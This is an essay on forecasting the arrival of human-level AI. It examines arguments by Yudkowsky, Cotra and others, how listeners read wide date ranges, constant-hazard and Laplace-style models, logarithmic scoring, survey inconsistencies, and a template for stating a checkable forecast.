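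Carl Shulman questioned whether ideas and computing power are separate factors. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he credited hardware with most of the progress. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that were useless on slower machines. If he is right, researchers tend to find the missing ideas once the hardware is ready for them, and hardware trends give some evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

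The evidence from chess is mixed on whether hardware or software matters more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made winning more than 1,000 times cheaper. That makes hardware look more important, but he added that no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old programs up to the standard of 2015.

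### Does one unknown ruin a forecast?

Moravec's forecast failed because he assumed that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the brain. Yudkowsky was right that a single unknown can ruin a forecast like that. Cotra spread her probability over computing requirements that differed by a factor of 10^17. If available computing power grows a thousandfold every decade or so, that range covers roughly sixty years, so her uncertainty made the forecast much wider but did not make it worthless.

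This only works if more computation can eventually make up for missing ideas, or if the ideas follow the hardware as Shulman thought. If AGI needs an idea that has nothing to do with computing power, Cotra's dates could be far too early. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, one character suggests that AGI would probably exist by the time the best supercomputers could do 10^19 operations per second. Ten of Google's AI computing clusters could together do that in 2021, but AGI had not arrived.

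Yudkowsky raised a weakness in his own position during the dialogue. He called Cotra's estimate uninformative but also said that its date was too late, and an uninformative estimate would seem to give him no way to know which direction it was wrong in. He admitted that there was "some justice" in this objection, but said that her method provided very little information and that he had other reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Elsewhere he acknowledged that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050, so even he did not treat every date as equally plausible.

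Before GPT-4 existed, he also guessed that simply making GPT-3's design bigger would stop helping at about GPT-4's level. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also added new kinds of training, so their progress doesn't cleanly test his guess.

The argument that nobody can give a date assumes that human-level AI depends on undiscovered ideas, and that nobody can count those ideas or say when they will come. If present methods turn out to be enough, no such ideas are needed, and the date would depend on chips, money, data and engineering. These are uncertain too, but much easier to track.

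Abram Demski, who had given Kruel a median of 2027, argued for something close to this in a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* By then he thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. He pointed out that AI companies had already changed their methods twice in a few years. In 2022 OpenAI added training based on people's judgements of the AI's answers, and in 2024 it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers who fail to make AI more capable can try again, so he expected them to keep fixing flaws until AI was good enough to take over their work.

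Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that evolution had found many algorithmic ideas through an enormous search, and that people had found only a few. He saw no reason to assume that success at familiar tasks would soon extend to truly new ones. Demski agreed that language models did badly at new tasks, and said that when he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one with a basic logical error. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so his evidence is out of date. This doesn't prove that AI has all the algorithmic ideas it needs.

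Demski said his own estimate changed depending on whom he talked to. His median tended to be decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to people who expected AI soon.

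## What does so wide a range tell a listener?

Someone who thinks human-level AI depends on undiscovered ideas may have good reason to give a very wide range of dates. But listeners can turn that range into very different probabilities. From "one month or fifty years," one listener could calculate a 20% chance of human-level AI within ten years and another could calculate 75%, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

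### Filling in the range

Suppose both listeners assume that human-level AI will certainly arrive between one month and fifty years from now, and that the speaker has no reason to favour any part of the range.

The first listener gives every year the same probability. If the range runs from *a* to *b* years, the chance of arrival by time *t* is

(t − a) / (b − a)

Here *a* is 1/12 and *b* is 50, so each year gets about 2% and the median is about 25 years.

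The second listener thinks in proportions, and finds a wait of one to two months as plausible as a wait of 25 to 50 years. This listener gives every doubling of the wait the same probability, which means spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of time. The chance of arrival by time *t* is then

ln(t / a) / ln(b / a)

Each doubling gets about 11%, and the median is the square root of *a* × *b*, or about two years.

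| Chance of arrival within | Even over years | Even over the logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 39% |
| 5 years | 10% | 64% |
| 10 years | 20% | 75% |
| 25 years | 50% | 89% |
| Median | 25 years | 2 years |

With either spread, the listener ends up with strong opinions, though the speaker may only have meant "I don't know." The first listener is 80% sure that human-level AI is more than ten years away, and the second gives it an 11% chance of arriving during the second month.

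The second method also depends heavily on the near end of the range, which speakers may choose mainly for effect. If the speaker had said "one day or fifty years," the first listener's median would still be 25 years, but the second's would fall from two years to less than five months. For McCarthy's "five to 500 years," the two medians are about 250 years and 50 years.

Real listeners disagree in much the same way. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people vary substantially in how they imagine the probabilities behind a range. A review of such research, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that most people imagined either equal chances throughout or a peak in the middle, but some imagined a U shape, with the ends most likely. The U shape is a natural way to hear "one month *or* fifty years," because "or" suggests a choice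 between two outcomes.

Listeners may also interpret the range to fit their existing views. Someone who already fears AI may hear mostly "one month," while someone who finds the fear silly may hear "fifty years." Two experiments in *Seeing What You Want to See* showed that people's motivations and worldviews affected how they interpreted an ambiguous range, even after the researchers accounted for differences in skill with numbers. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

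A listener could also carry on as if nothing will change. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson warns against using radical ignorance as an excuse for this. In practice, carrying on this way puts nearly all the probability at the fifty-year end of the range, which the speaker never did.

Even a forecaster with a full distribution can confuse people by reporting only one number from it. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that a "two-year timeline" could refer to a median or an average. For the second listener above, the median is two years, the average is about eight, and the most likely moment is one month from now. An average also becomes infinite or undefined if the forecaster gives any probability to human-level AI never arriving, unless they leave that possibility out.

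### A constant chance of arrival

Both listeners assumed that human-level AI could not arrive in less than a month or more than fifty years. A forecaster can avoid such cut-offs by starting from the hazard rate, the chance of arrival in the next period given that it has not happened yet. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant.

Radioactive atoms behave this way. An atom's half-life is its median remaining life, no matter how long it has already lasted. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) explains this property and applies the same mathematics to how often AI systems fail at long tasks.

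Suppose a forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate and has a median of ten years. The chance of arrival by time *t*, in years, is

1 − 2^(−t/10)

A forecaster might give human-level AI a 6.7% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The chance of arrival in the first month would then be 0.58%, and the chance of a wait longer than fifty years would be 3.1%. This forecaster could honestly say that human-level AI might take a month or fifty years, even though more than 96% of the probability lies between those extremes.

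The 80% interval runs from about 1.5 to 33 years. It is that wide even though the forecaster claims to know the hazard rate exactly, so a wide interval does not necessarily mean that the forecaster knows little about the process.

### When a date keeps receding

This forecaster gave a 50% chance to human-level AI arriving in the first ten years, 25% to the next ten and 25% to everything after that. If the first ten years pass without it, the other two possibilities are equally likely, so the forecaster's median is still ten years away. A forecaster can therefore honestly answer "ten years away" for decades.

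In an argument about this on the LessWrong forum, one person noted that people keep expecting fusion power in 25 years, but that the same forecast is always reasonable for a single atom of promethium-145. This radioactive isotope has a half-life of 17.7 years, so an atom's average remaining life is about 25 years, however old it is. Another person replied that physicists expect this of an atom, but that if they had predicted a sample would decay by a certain date and kept postponing the date without changing their theory, something would be wrong with the physics.

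According to the reply, whether a receding date is an error depends on what the forecaster originally believed about the waiting time. The table below shows how four forecasts should change if ten years pass without human-level AI and the forecasters learn nothing else. The last is a narrow forecast, a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of seven years and a standard deviation of two, which puts about 95% of the probability between 3 and 11 years.

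| Forecast | Median wait at the start | Median wait ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Even over years | 25 years | 20 years |
| Even over the logarithm of time | 2 years | 12 years |
| Constant hazard rate | 10 years | 10 years |
| Normal, mean 7 and standard deviation 2 | 7 years | 8 months |

The narrow forecaster should now expect human-level AI within months. If they announce another seven years instead, they have abandoned their original forecast and should admit it and explain what they got wrong. The second listener's estimate of the remaining wait grows sixfold without any change of mind, because they gave so much probability to the first few years that only the slower possibilities remain once those years have passed.

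A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate can't keep giving the same estimate forever. If the median wait is ten years, the chance of waiting at least fifty is only 1 in 32. After five decades of "ten years away," a listener could reasonably suspect that the rate was always much lower.

Physicists can measure the half-life of a promethium isotope by watching many atoms, but human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can measure its hazard rate directly. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains a model by Tom Davidson that accounts for this. Like Muehlhauser and Salamon's weighted coin, the model gives every year the same unknown chance of success, and the forecaster lowers their estimate of that chance after each year without success.

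Laplace's rule, the classic method for estimating the chance of a first success after repeated failures, gives a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* failures. After 60 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 62 and the median wait is 61 years. After ten more failures, the median wait is 71 years. The median date is now twenty years later than before, because each failure uses up a year and also makes success look harder. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson rejects the rule's starting point, a 50% chance of success in the first year, as implausibly high. If the forecaster starts at 1% instead and learns from failures in the same way, the chance after 60 of them is 1 in 160.

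When the explanation appeared on LessWrong as *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a commenter objected that assuming a constant chance of success makes sense only over very short periods. Edison's attempts to make a light bulb might fit the model, but they were a small part of the history of work on electric lighting, in which later attempts had much better chances than early ones. The objection is serious for AI because money, computing power and knowledge have all grown enormously. If the chance of success each year is rising, the expected wait should get shorter, and it would be harder to excuse forecasts that keep moving the date back.

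Years without human-level AI might also make people doubt that it will come at all. A commenter in a 2011 LessWrong thread, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, calculated how fast that doubt should grow for someone who starts out 90% sure it will come. If that person spreads the probability evenly from 2000 to 2100, reaching 2050 without AI lowers their confidence only to about 82%. With a normal distribution centred on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, confidence is still 82% in 2050 but falls to 17% by 2070. A constant hazard rate with an average wait of fifty years leaves it at 69% in 2070. Missed dates should therefore lower confidence much more when the forecast is narrow than when it is broad.

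### Scoring a forecast of a date

Comparing these forecasts after the event requires a scoring rule. The obvious rule, awarding points in proportion to the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, rewards false certainty. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky imagines a light that flashes red 60% of the time and blue or green 20% of the time each. A forecaster who honestly gives those probabilities earns an average of 0.44 points per flash, while one who claims to be certain of red earns 0.60.

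A "proper" scoring rule removes this temptation, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Yudkowsky adds a second requirement, that the total should be the same whether you score a series of events one at a time or all together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that human-level AI does not arrive in the next ten years and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that it arrives in the ten years after that. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. The two separate scores must add up to the score for that 25%, so the score has to be the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, argues for this rule partly because it is the only proper rule that depends only on that probability.

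With base-2 logarithms, scores are measured in bits, and each halving of the probability lowers the score by one bit. A 50% forecast of something that happens scores −1. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025, so that forecast scores −5.4.

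The probability of arrival at one exact moment is zero, so for a date the score uses the probability density, which here is roughly the chance per year around the time of arrival. These are the scores in bits for three possible arrival times:

| Human-level AI arrives after | Even over years | Even over the logarithm | Constant hazard rate | Normal, mean 7, s.d. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −5.6 | −3.7 | −4.1 | −6.8 |
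| 7 years | −5.6 | −5.5 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 25 years | −5.6 | −7.3 | −6.4 | −60.8 |

If human-level AI arrives at two years, the logarithmic spread scores about 2 bits better than the even one, because its density there is nearly four times as high. If it arrives at 25 years, the even spread scores 1.7 bits better. The two densities cross at about 7.8 years, so earlier arrival would favour the second listener's logarithmic spread and later arrival would favour the first listener's even one. The claim both listeners started from gives no reason to choose one spread over the other.

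The narrow forecast scores best by far if human-level AI arrives after seven years. It gains 3.3 bits over the even spread because it assigns that time ten times the density. If the wait is 25 years, it loses 55 bits because it assigns that time about 40 quadrillion times less density. Someone who says "about seven years" probably doesn't mean anything so extreme. The normal distribution has very thin tails, so a forecaster who chooses it without much thought ends up claiming near-certainty about dates they have hardly considered.

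A forecaster can avoid this mistake with little loss of score. Suppose the narrow forecaster keeps 90% of the probability where it was and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole fifty years, in case their theory is wrong. This lowers the score by less than 0.2 bits if human-level AI arrives after seven years, and raises it from −60.8 to −9.0 if it takes 25 years.

Forecasters may hesitate to widen their ranges because listeners like narrow ones. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Although they knew the answer was 159, 90% preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300," the only one that contained it.

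Their preference made some sense, because the narrow estimate was off by only nine countries. But people listening to AI forecasts may have to wait decades to check how far off a narrow estimate is. Yaniv and Foster point out that forecasters get credit right away for being informative, but only later for being accurate.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, even when they try to make them wide. In one of the same researchers' studies, 43 people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the typical person would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide. The speaker who said "one month or fifty years" avoided this common error, though the estimate may have other faults.

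### What could prove the range wrong?

A range can be so wide that it is almost certainly right but almost useless. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern gives the example of saying that the UK's population is between 1 million and 1 billion. The upper end of that range is 1,000 times the lower end, and fifty years is 600 times one month.

Armstrong and colleagues count a statement about AI as a prediction only if it is falsifiable, and note that people who believe a real prediction expect to see different things from people who don't. "It could take one month or fifty years" fails this test if it means only that those dates are possible, because the speaker could still say they had been possible if human-level AI arrived next week or in 200 years. If it means that human-level AI will arrive between those dates, it is falsifiable. But after the first month, only fifty years without human-level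 AI could refute it, and a listener who is 40 now would be 90 by then.

A speaker might also claim too much credit afterwards. If human-level AI arrives in eight years, someone who said "one month or fifty years" can point out that eight is in the range. Yudkowsky shows why this deserves little credit, using a quantity that could be any whole number from 0 to 99 and turns out to be 51. One theory gave 51 a 90% chance. A vaguer theory gave 90% to the fifties as a whole, so only about 9% to 51. Both were right, but the result favours the precise theory by ten to one. The vague theory still does better than complete ignorance, which would have given 51 a 1% chance, but a theory that put 90% on the numbers from 0 to 9 does worse.

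Stating a probability makes so wide a range much more informative, though some people object to putting numbers on such a question at all. "A 20% chance within ten years" commits the speaker to an 80% chance of no arrival in that time, and others can compare this with rival forecasts before human-level AI exists. Suppose a second forecast gives a 75% chance of arrival within the same ten years. If the decade passes without human-level AI, the evidence favours the first forecast by about three to one, and each year along the way provides a smaller test of the same kind.

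One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and since human-level AI will arrive only once, the others have to be about nearer events, such as the Olympiad medal. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can tell you nothing, as when someone answers "50%" to ten yes-or-no questions. Yudkowsky compares this person with one who is 90% sure of every answer and gets two wrong. The second person is overconfident but has a better logarithmic score, because they gave the ten correct answers a joint probability of about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for the person who always said 50%.

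Even a stated probability can't be tested if nobody can tell whether the event has happened. Armstrong and colleagues mention a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which means nothing until you work out what would count as one. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected people to disagree for years about whether AI had reached the point where it "could take over from humanity," as they already do about whether AGI has arrived. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years therefore also needs to name something people can check, as Muehlhauser did by using the US government's list of occupations.

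## Should forecasters give years, probabilities or neither?

Forecasters who have a checkable event in mind still have to decide how to say when they expect it. Some name a year, some describe a range in words, some assign probabilities to many dates, and some refuse to answer. One person could respond in all four ways without changing their mind, but each would give listeners a different impression.

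### One year

A year is easy to remember, and it can bring a disagreement into the open, as it did when Shulman told Yudkowsky his median.

A year also gives people something to plan around, and they often rely on it too much. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged people to spend less time discussing dates and more time talking to their elected representatives. A commenter who disagreed with much of the post still accepted that people "excessively plan around a median year" when they should plan around a distribution. Someone whose median is 2035 and who will be ready in 2035 has, by their own estimate, an even chance of being late.

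*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had its year in the title. Yudkowsky thought the authors would lose credibility for this once 2027 came. A member of the team replied that they had never confidently predicted AGI in 2027, and had made clear on their website that it was roughly the single most likely year. But the most likely of many years can still be unlikely. If 2027 has a 15% chance, there is an 85% chance that it will pass without AGI arriving, and people who know only the title will then think the authors were wrong.

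Some people who name a year may mainly be expressing an attitude. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes "Platt's law", which holds that people put powerful AI about 30 years away, whatever the current year. The law is named after the same Charles Platt whose complaint led Vinge to give calendar years. Thirty years suggests that the problem is hard but not impossible, and is far enough off that nobody will ask which current research could get there.

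To see how far experts think in calendar dates rather than a fixed number of years, Alexander compared Grace's 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about the same 32 AI milestones. Experts who had calendar dates in mind and had learned nothing new should have given the same dates both times, while those who always gave the same number of years should have given dates six years later in the second survey. The median change was three years, halfway between the two.

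### Ranges in words

Words suit people who have a general idea of the timing but couldn't defend a number. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, summarises expert opinion as saying that human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime". This answers the question many readers care about most, but "your lifetime" could mean another ten years if you are 80 and another eighty if you are a child. Further down, the same page makes the weaker claim that human-level AI is "plausible" within the lifetimes of most people alive today. A 10% chance is enough to make something plausible, but "likely" suggests more than 50%.

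Forecasters also sometimes use words when they have already worked out a number. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, once announced that its researchers had no consensus on timelines, but that their combined estimate gave a "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not having arrived by, for example, 2035. One reader could take this to mean 40% and another 80%. MIRI added that its staff now thought arrival before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, so readers knew that this probability had risen but not what it had been.

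A forecast of "10 to 50 years" may often be no more informative than "I don't know," though it sounds more respectable. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to choose this range. He thought anything sooner seems unreasonable to them because they see no clear path to the technology, and anything later seems overconfident because they know of no specific obstacle.

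Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, expressed their estimates differently. In 2023 Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years for AI that matches or surpasses people, with at least 90% confidence. LeCun estimated several years, perhaps a decade, but added that the distribution had a "long tail", meaning it could take much longer.

The middles of these two forecasts are not far apart. But Bengio's range ends in 2043, so a later arrival would count against him, while LeCun could say he had warned of a long wait. A "long tail" could mean a 5% chance of waiting more than thirty years or a 40% chance. LeCun did tell listeners in which direction he was more likely to be wrong, which Bengio's two numbers didn't show. If he had also said how much probability was in the tail, his claim would have been testable.

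### Refusing to answer

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that naming particular years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared that the numbers would be worse than the intuitions and that he would start to rely on them. He also thought that dwelling on AGI timelines was bad for people's mental health, and that others might cope even worse than he did.

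He has a point about intuitions. You can be good at judging which research will lead somewhere and still be bad at converting that judgement into years, just as you can catch a ball without being able to calculate its path. Once you have said "2040", you may keep defending it after you have forgotten how little it was based on. But if you keep an intuition to yourself, other people can't examine it, and you can't check afterwards whether it was any good.

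Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had other worries, although he gave his estimates anyway. One was that numbers contribute to information cascades, in which people copy one another's opinions and then treat the agreement as evidence. Suppose one respected researcher says 2035, and nine others who privately thought 2060 move their answers to about 2040. A newcomer hears ten experts agree but learns little beyond the first one's view.

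Muehlhauser noticed that simple extrapolations of computing power gave dates close to those in expert surveys. This agreement would be encouraging if the two were independent, but he thought that many of the experts already knew Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations, and that these may have strongly influenced their answers.

Benson-Tilsen also objected that a number leaves out the reasoning behind it, which is often the most useful part. Muehlhauser's experience suggests that some forecasters don't know their own reasons. He found that almost nobody explained a forecast in enough detail for a critic to identify the number they disagreed about. He sometimes changed people's minds about part of their argument, such as how much to learn from past failures, but they rarely changed their date. He concluded that their arguments might never have produced their dates, and that the same could be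 true of his own forecast.

These are good reasons to distrust a number given without explanation, but forecasters can still give estimates. They can write them down before hearing anyone else's and publish their reasons alongside them. Readers can then at least see when a forecaster's reasons change but the date doesn't.

Refusing to give years or probabilities is also hard to do consistently. In December 2022 Yudkowsky guessed on Twitter that AGI would take surprisingly long, and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". That child would start kindergarten in about 2028. A critic later argued that this remark, together with Yudkowsky's attacks on people who expected AGI around 2050, implied a median of 2028 to 2030. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037, this implied forecast would have done worse than Cotra's published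 one.

The critic may have read too much into one bleak joke. Still, someone who says other people's dates are too late is making a forecast, and it's fair to judge them on it even if they don't give a year. Refusing to give a date is most convincing from people who also don't say whether anyone else's dates are too early or too late.

### The argument over "I don't know"

In *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (2011), the mathematician John Baez asked Yudkowsky when self-improving AI might arrive. Baez was turning to environmental problems and wanted a rough guess to help him decide what to work on. If AI would come too late to help with the ecological crisis, he thought, perhaps he should look for short-term solutions.

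Yudkowsky argued that the date should not dominate the decision, because the risk from AI was so large and so few people were working on it. On timing, he argued, as in his later fire-alarm essay, that a problem can feel very hard even when a solution is near. A breakthrough might make the rest look easy or show that another twenty years of work remained.

"I seriously have no idea when AI is going to show up," he told Baez, but he would be "genuinely and deeply shocked" if it took another century, unless civilisation collapsed first. He imagined somebody insisting that a rational person must have a probability distribution, and replied that he suspected his own behaviour was not consistent enough to reveal one. But he said that if he split his planning effort evenly between AI arriving before and after a certain date, that date would be something like 2030.

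This answer contains a refusal, a range in words and a median, which together are fairly informative. He saw about an even chance that human-level AI would arrive within 19 years and only a small chance that it would take more than a hundred.

That April, LessWrong users discussed *What To Do*, a follow-up post in which Baez considered whether to work on AI or the environment. Yudkowsky had already explained that he had no logical way of knowing the timescale and was reluctant to make one up. He found it much harder to guess when an intelligence explosion would happen than whether it would. A commenter accused him of hypocrisy for saying "I don't know" after telling other people not to hide behind it.

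In *I don't know* (2006), an edited instant-messenger conversation, someone Yudkowsky called X asked him how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had seen. Yudkowsky answered, "10 to 1000". He would take a bet at a million dollars to one that the tree had fewer than 20 apples, so he must already give that outcome a significant probability, whether he admitted it or not. Similarly, people who say "I don't know" about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, still have to sign up or not sign up.

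X objected that people might act on the guess, lose money and blame the person who made it. Yudkowsky agreed that "I don't know" can be a good way to stay out of trouble, such as with an angry boss, but called it a "political utterance" rather than a rational judgement. The boss still has to make a plan, and will make it without whatever the speaker knew. He thought the phrase was "always something to say, not to think", and also accepted saying it when two people already have the same probabilities, because the speaker then has nothing to add.

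The apple range had a fault, because the tree might well have no apples. A commenter pointed this out when the LessWrong user MinibearRex (2011) reposted the conversation, on the same day that Baez published his follow-up. People had raised this in 2006 too, and Yudkowsky had replied that he was assuming an apple tree in bloom. He hadn't told X this, so X couldn't have known that the range depended on it.

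One commenter in *What To Do* defended Yudkowsky against the charge that he was a hypocrite in 2011 by distinguishing between refusing to give any distribution and refusing to give one that is too narrow. The commenter argued that a widely spread distribution is "the technical way" to say "I don't know", and that Yudkowsky clearly had one, since he could say how he divided his planning. The commenter remembered the halfway date as 2040, with a question mark, but in the interview it was 2030.

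It seems fair to judge him by this defence, because he did give a median and something close to an upper limit in the interview. But he gave them reluctantly, after saying he had no idea, and a listener could easily have remembered only that disclaimer.

Another commenter replied that a more spread-out distribution puts less probability on the near future, so someone who really doesn't know when AI will arrive should feel safer. To this commenter, "50% before 2040" did not sound very uncertain.

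Becoming less certain lowers the chance of early arrival only if the original estimate was early. Suppose someone is sure that human-level AI will arrive within five years. If they become less sure and spread their probability evenly over fifty years, the chance they give to the next five falls from 100% to 10%, which should reassure them if they were worried about AI arriving soon. But if someone who was sure that it was 25 to 35 years away now spreads their probability evenly from 5 to 55 years, the chance they give to the next ten rises from zero to 10%, which should make them more worried.

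### When a probability is too little

One number can't convey everything a forecaster knows. In the comments on *I don't know*, a reader called Hal asked about a one-in-six chance of rolling a six on a die and a one-in-six guess about ancient life on Mars. Yudkowsky replied that you should bet at the same odds on both, but a little evidence could change the guess about Mars much more.

A commenter suggested that people could show this difference by giving two prices. They might buy a bet on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at 23 cents on the dollar and sell it at 29. For a bet on someone recovering from cryonic suspension by 2040, they might buy at 8 cents and sell at 44. Someone else saw no rational reason for the gap, since you should buy whenever you think the event is more likely than the price implies. A forecaster can give the same information more simply by saying what evidence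 would change the estimate, and by how much.

How much detail is worth giving also depends on what the listener has to decide. Another commenter imagined being 95% sure that a box weighed between 10 and 50 pounds. They would say "I don't know" if asked its weight, because the range is too wide for most purposes. But if you wanted to send the box by a courier with a 70-pound limit, they could tell you it was very probably light enough. If the mafia would kill you over a failed delivery, they would tell you where you could weigh the box.

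"One month or fifty years" is similar. It is useless for choosing when to finish a research project, but it could be enough for a 20-year-old who only wants to know whether human-level AI might arrive before they retire. *Timescales Matter*, a reply on LessWrong to the Baez interview, describes a harder decision. The writer thought long-term campaigning was probably pointless if AGI was likely within a couple of decades, and that working on AGI was probably pointless if it would take more than a century. The writer found not knowing which was true "almost physically painful". A forecaster's refusal to give any estimate offers little help with that choice.

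Numbers might not have helped them either. One commenter replied that everyone was putting different garbage into the calculation and getting garbage out, so the writer should stop expecting to improve the guess. Another suggested The Uncertain Future, a web tool built to clarify questions of timing. The writer found it required too many guesses about things nobody knew, such as how closely a program would have to simulate a brain.

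In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky complained that a long, careful report with many alternative calculations makes readers trust the whole thing more, even if it includes pages on how it could be wrong. The warning is fair, but putting the weakest assumption next to the result is a better precaution than doing less work.

Probabilities can also be as vague as words. In *What To Do*, people discussed a remark by Yudkowsky about the odds of badly designed AI wiping out humanity. One commenter listed four things he might have meant, from "easily larger than 10%" down to there being a compelling argument for at least 1%. The commenter also wished he had attached a date, since 10% over fifty years and 10% over all of history are very different risks. Someone else found it hard to imagine a rational estimate below about 12%, assuming civilisation lasted long enough to build such an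 AI, but didn't know how to estimate when that would be.

### Same question, different numbers

The same people can give very different distributions in a survey, depending on the wording of the questions. In 2016, Grace surveyed leading AI researchers, and 352 replied. Some of her questions gave a probability and asked for a year, such as the year by which AI had a 50% chance of reaching a milestone. Others gave a year and asked for a probability, such as the chance that AI would reach the milestone by 2026.

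Alexander points out that forecasters often gave inconsistent answers when asked for a year and when asked for a probability. When Grace asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of succeeding at one image-classification task, the answer was 2020. When she asked for the chance of success by 2026, the answer was also 50%, even though that allowed six more years.

The mismatch was much bigger for the questions about human-level AI. The median answer was 2061 for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 for when it would be possible to build machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply.

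Different definitions can't justify this gap. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 77 years later. The next two surveys had gaps of 104 and 69 years, which suggests that the mismatch was not a fluke.

The question about all occupations came after a list of questions about particular jobs. Perhaps the researchers still had the hardest of those jobs in mind, or perhaps they pictured employers replacing everyone, though the question was only about what machines could do. Alexander suspects that most of them had no settled opinion and formed one on the spot. Many worked on things like computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. Wording affected the answers in a 2010 poll, in which more Americans supported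 the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to serve.

The best argument against asking everyone for numbers is that people can give inconsistent ones. Someone who says 2061 to one question and 2138 to another would have misled you less by saying "I don't know." But we know about the inconsistency only because Grace asked for numbers. If the researchers had answered "some time this century or later" to both questions, they would have seemed consistent.

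Forecasters can run the same test on themselves. A forecaster whose median year for machines that can do every task is 2040 can also estimate the probability that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2040. If that probability is less than 50%, the forecaster should revise at least one estimate before sharing either.

### A better version of the claim

Most of these problems come from something the forecaster left out. A useful forecast of human-level AI has six parts:

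1. A definition that people can check. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* could not see how to tell when half of people had become "permanently unemployable" and not just unemployed.
2. The conditions. Müller and Bostrom told their experts to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Yudkowsky assumed that the tree was in bloom but didn't mention it.
3. Three dates, by which arrival has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. With these, Bengio's listeners would have known whether he leaned towards 5 years or 20, and LeCun's would have known how long his tail was.
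4. The date of the estimate, because people go on quoting old forecasts after the forecaster has abandoned them.
5. The main reasons, so that others can disagree with a particular step instead of copying the result.
6. What would change the estimate.

Someone who has said that human-level AI could take "one month or fifty years" might use the list to produce this, with invented numbers:

> As of December 2026, I give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2036 and a 90% chance by the end of 2076. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. I mean AI that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median person paid to do them, with at most six months of training and at no greater cost than the worker. I'm assuming that no war, disaster or ban stops the research. My range is wide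 because present methods may need only modest improvements or may lack several ideas that nobody has had yet. I'd halve my median wait if an AI learned an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee does. If three more years of heavy spending brought little progress on such jobs, I'd double it.

The speaker takes fifty years seriously, as the upper end of their 80% interval, but the chance of human-level AI arriving within one month is only about 0.4% if the 10% is spread evenly up to the end of 2028. The speaker may have meant this all along, but nobody could have worked it out from "one month or fifty years."

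In casual conversation, a forecaster could shorten a paragraph like that to "Probably within ten years, but I wouldn't be shocked by two or by fifty," and give the rest if asked.

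## How did the estimates turn out, and how far apart are they now?

Human-level AI had not arrived by December 2026, at least on definitions that require it to do most human jobs. AI had solved mathematical problems that people had been stuck on for decades, so it was well past human level at some kinds of work. But even Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already take over all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

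### Which early dates have passed

The dates in Good's forecasts have all passed except 2059, because in 1959 he also thought human-level AI would probably arrive within a hundred years. Moravec's date of 2010 has passed, and so has every date Yudkowsky gave between September 1999 and January 2002. In the 1972 survey, the 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years were right, and everyone else was too early.

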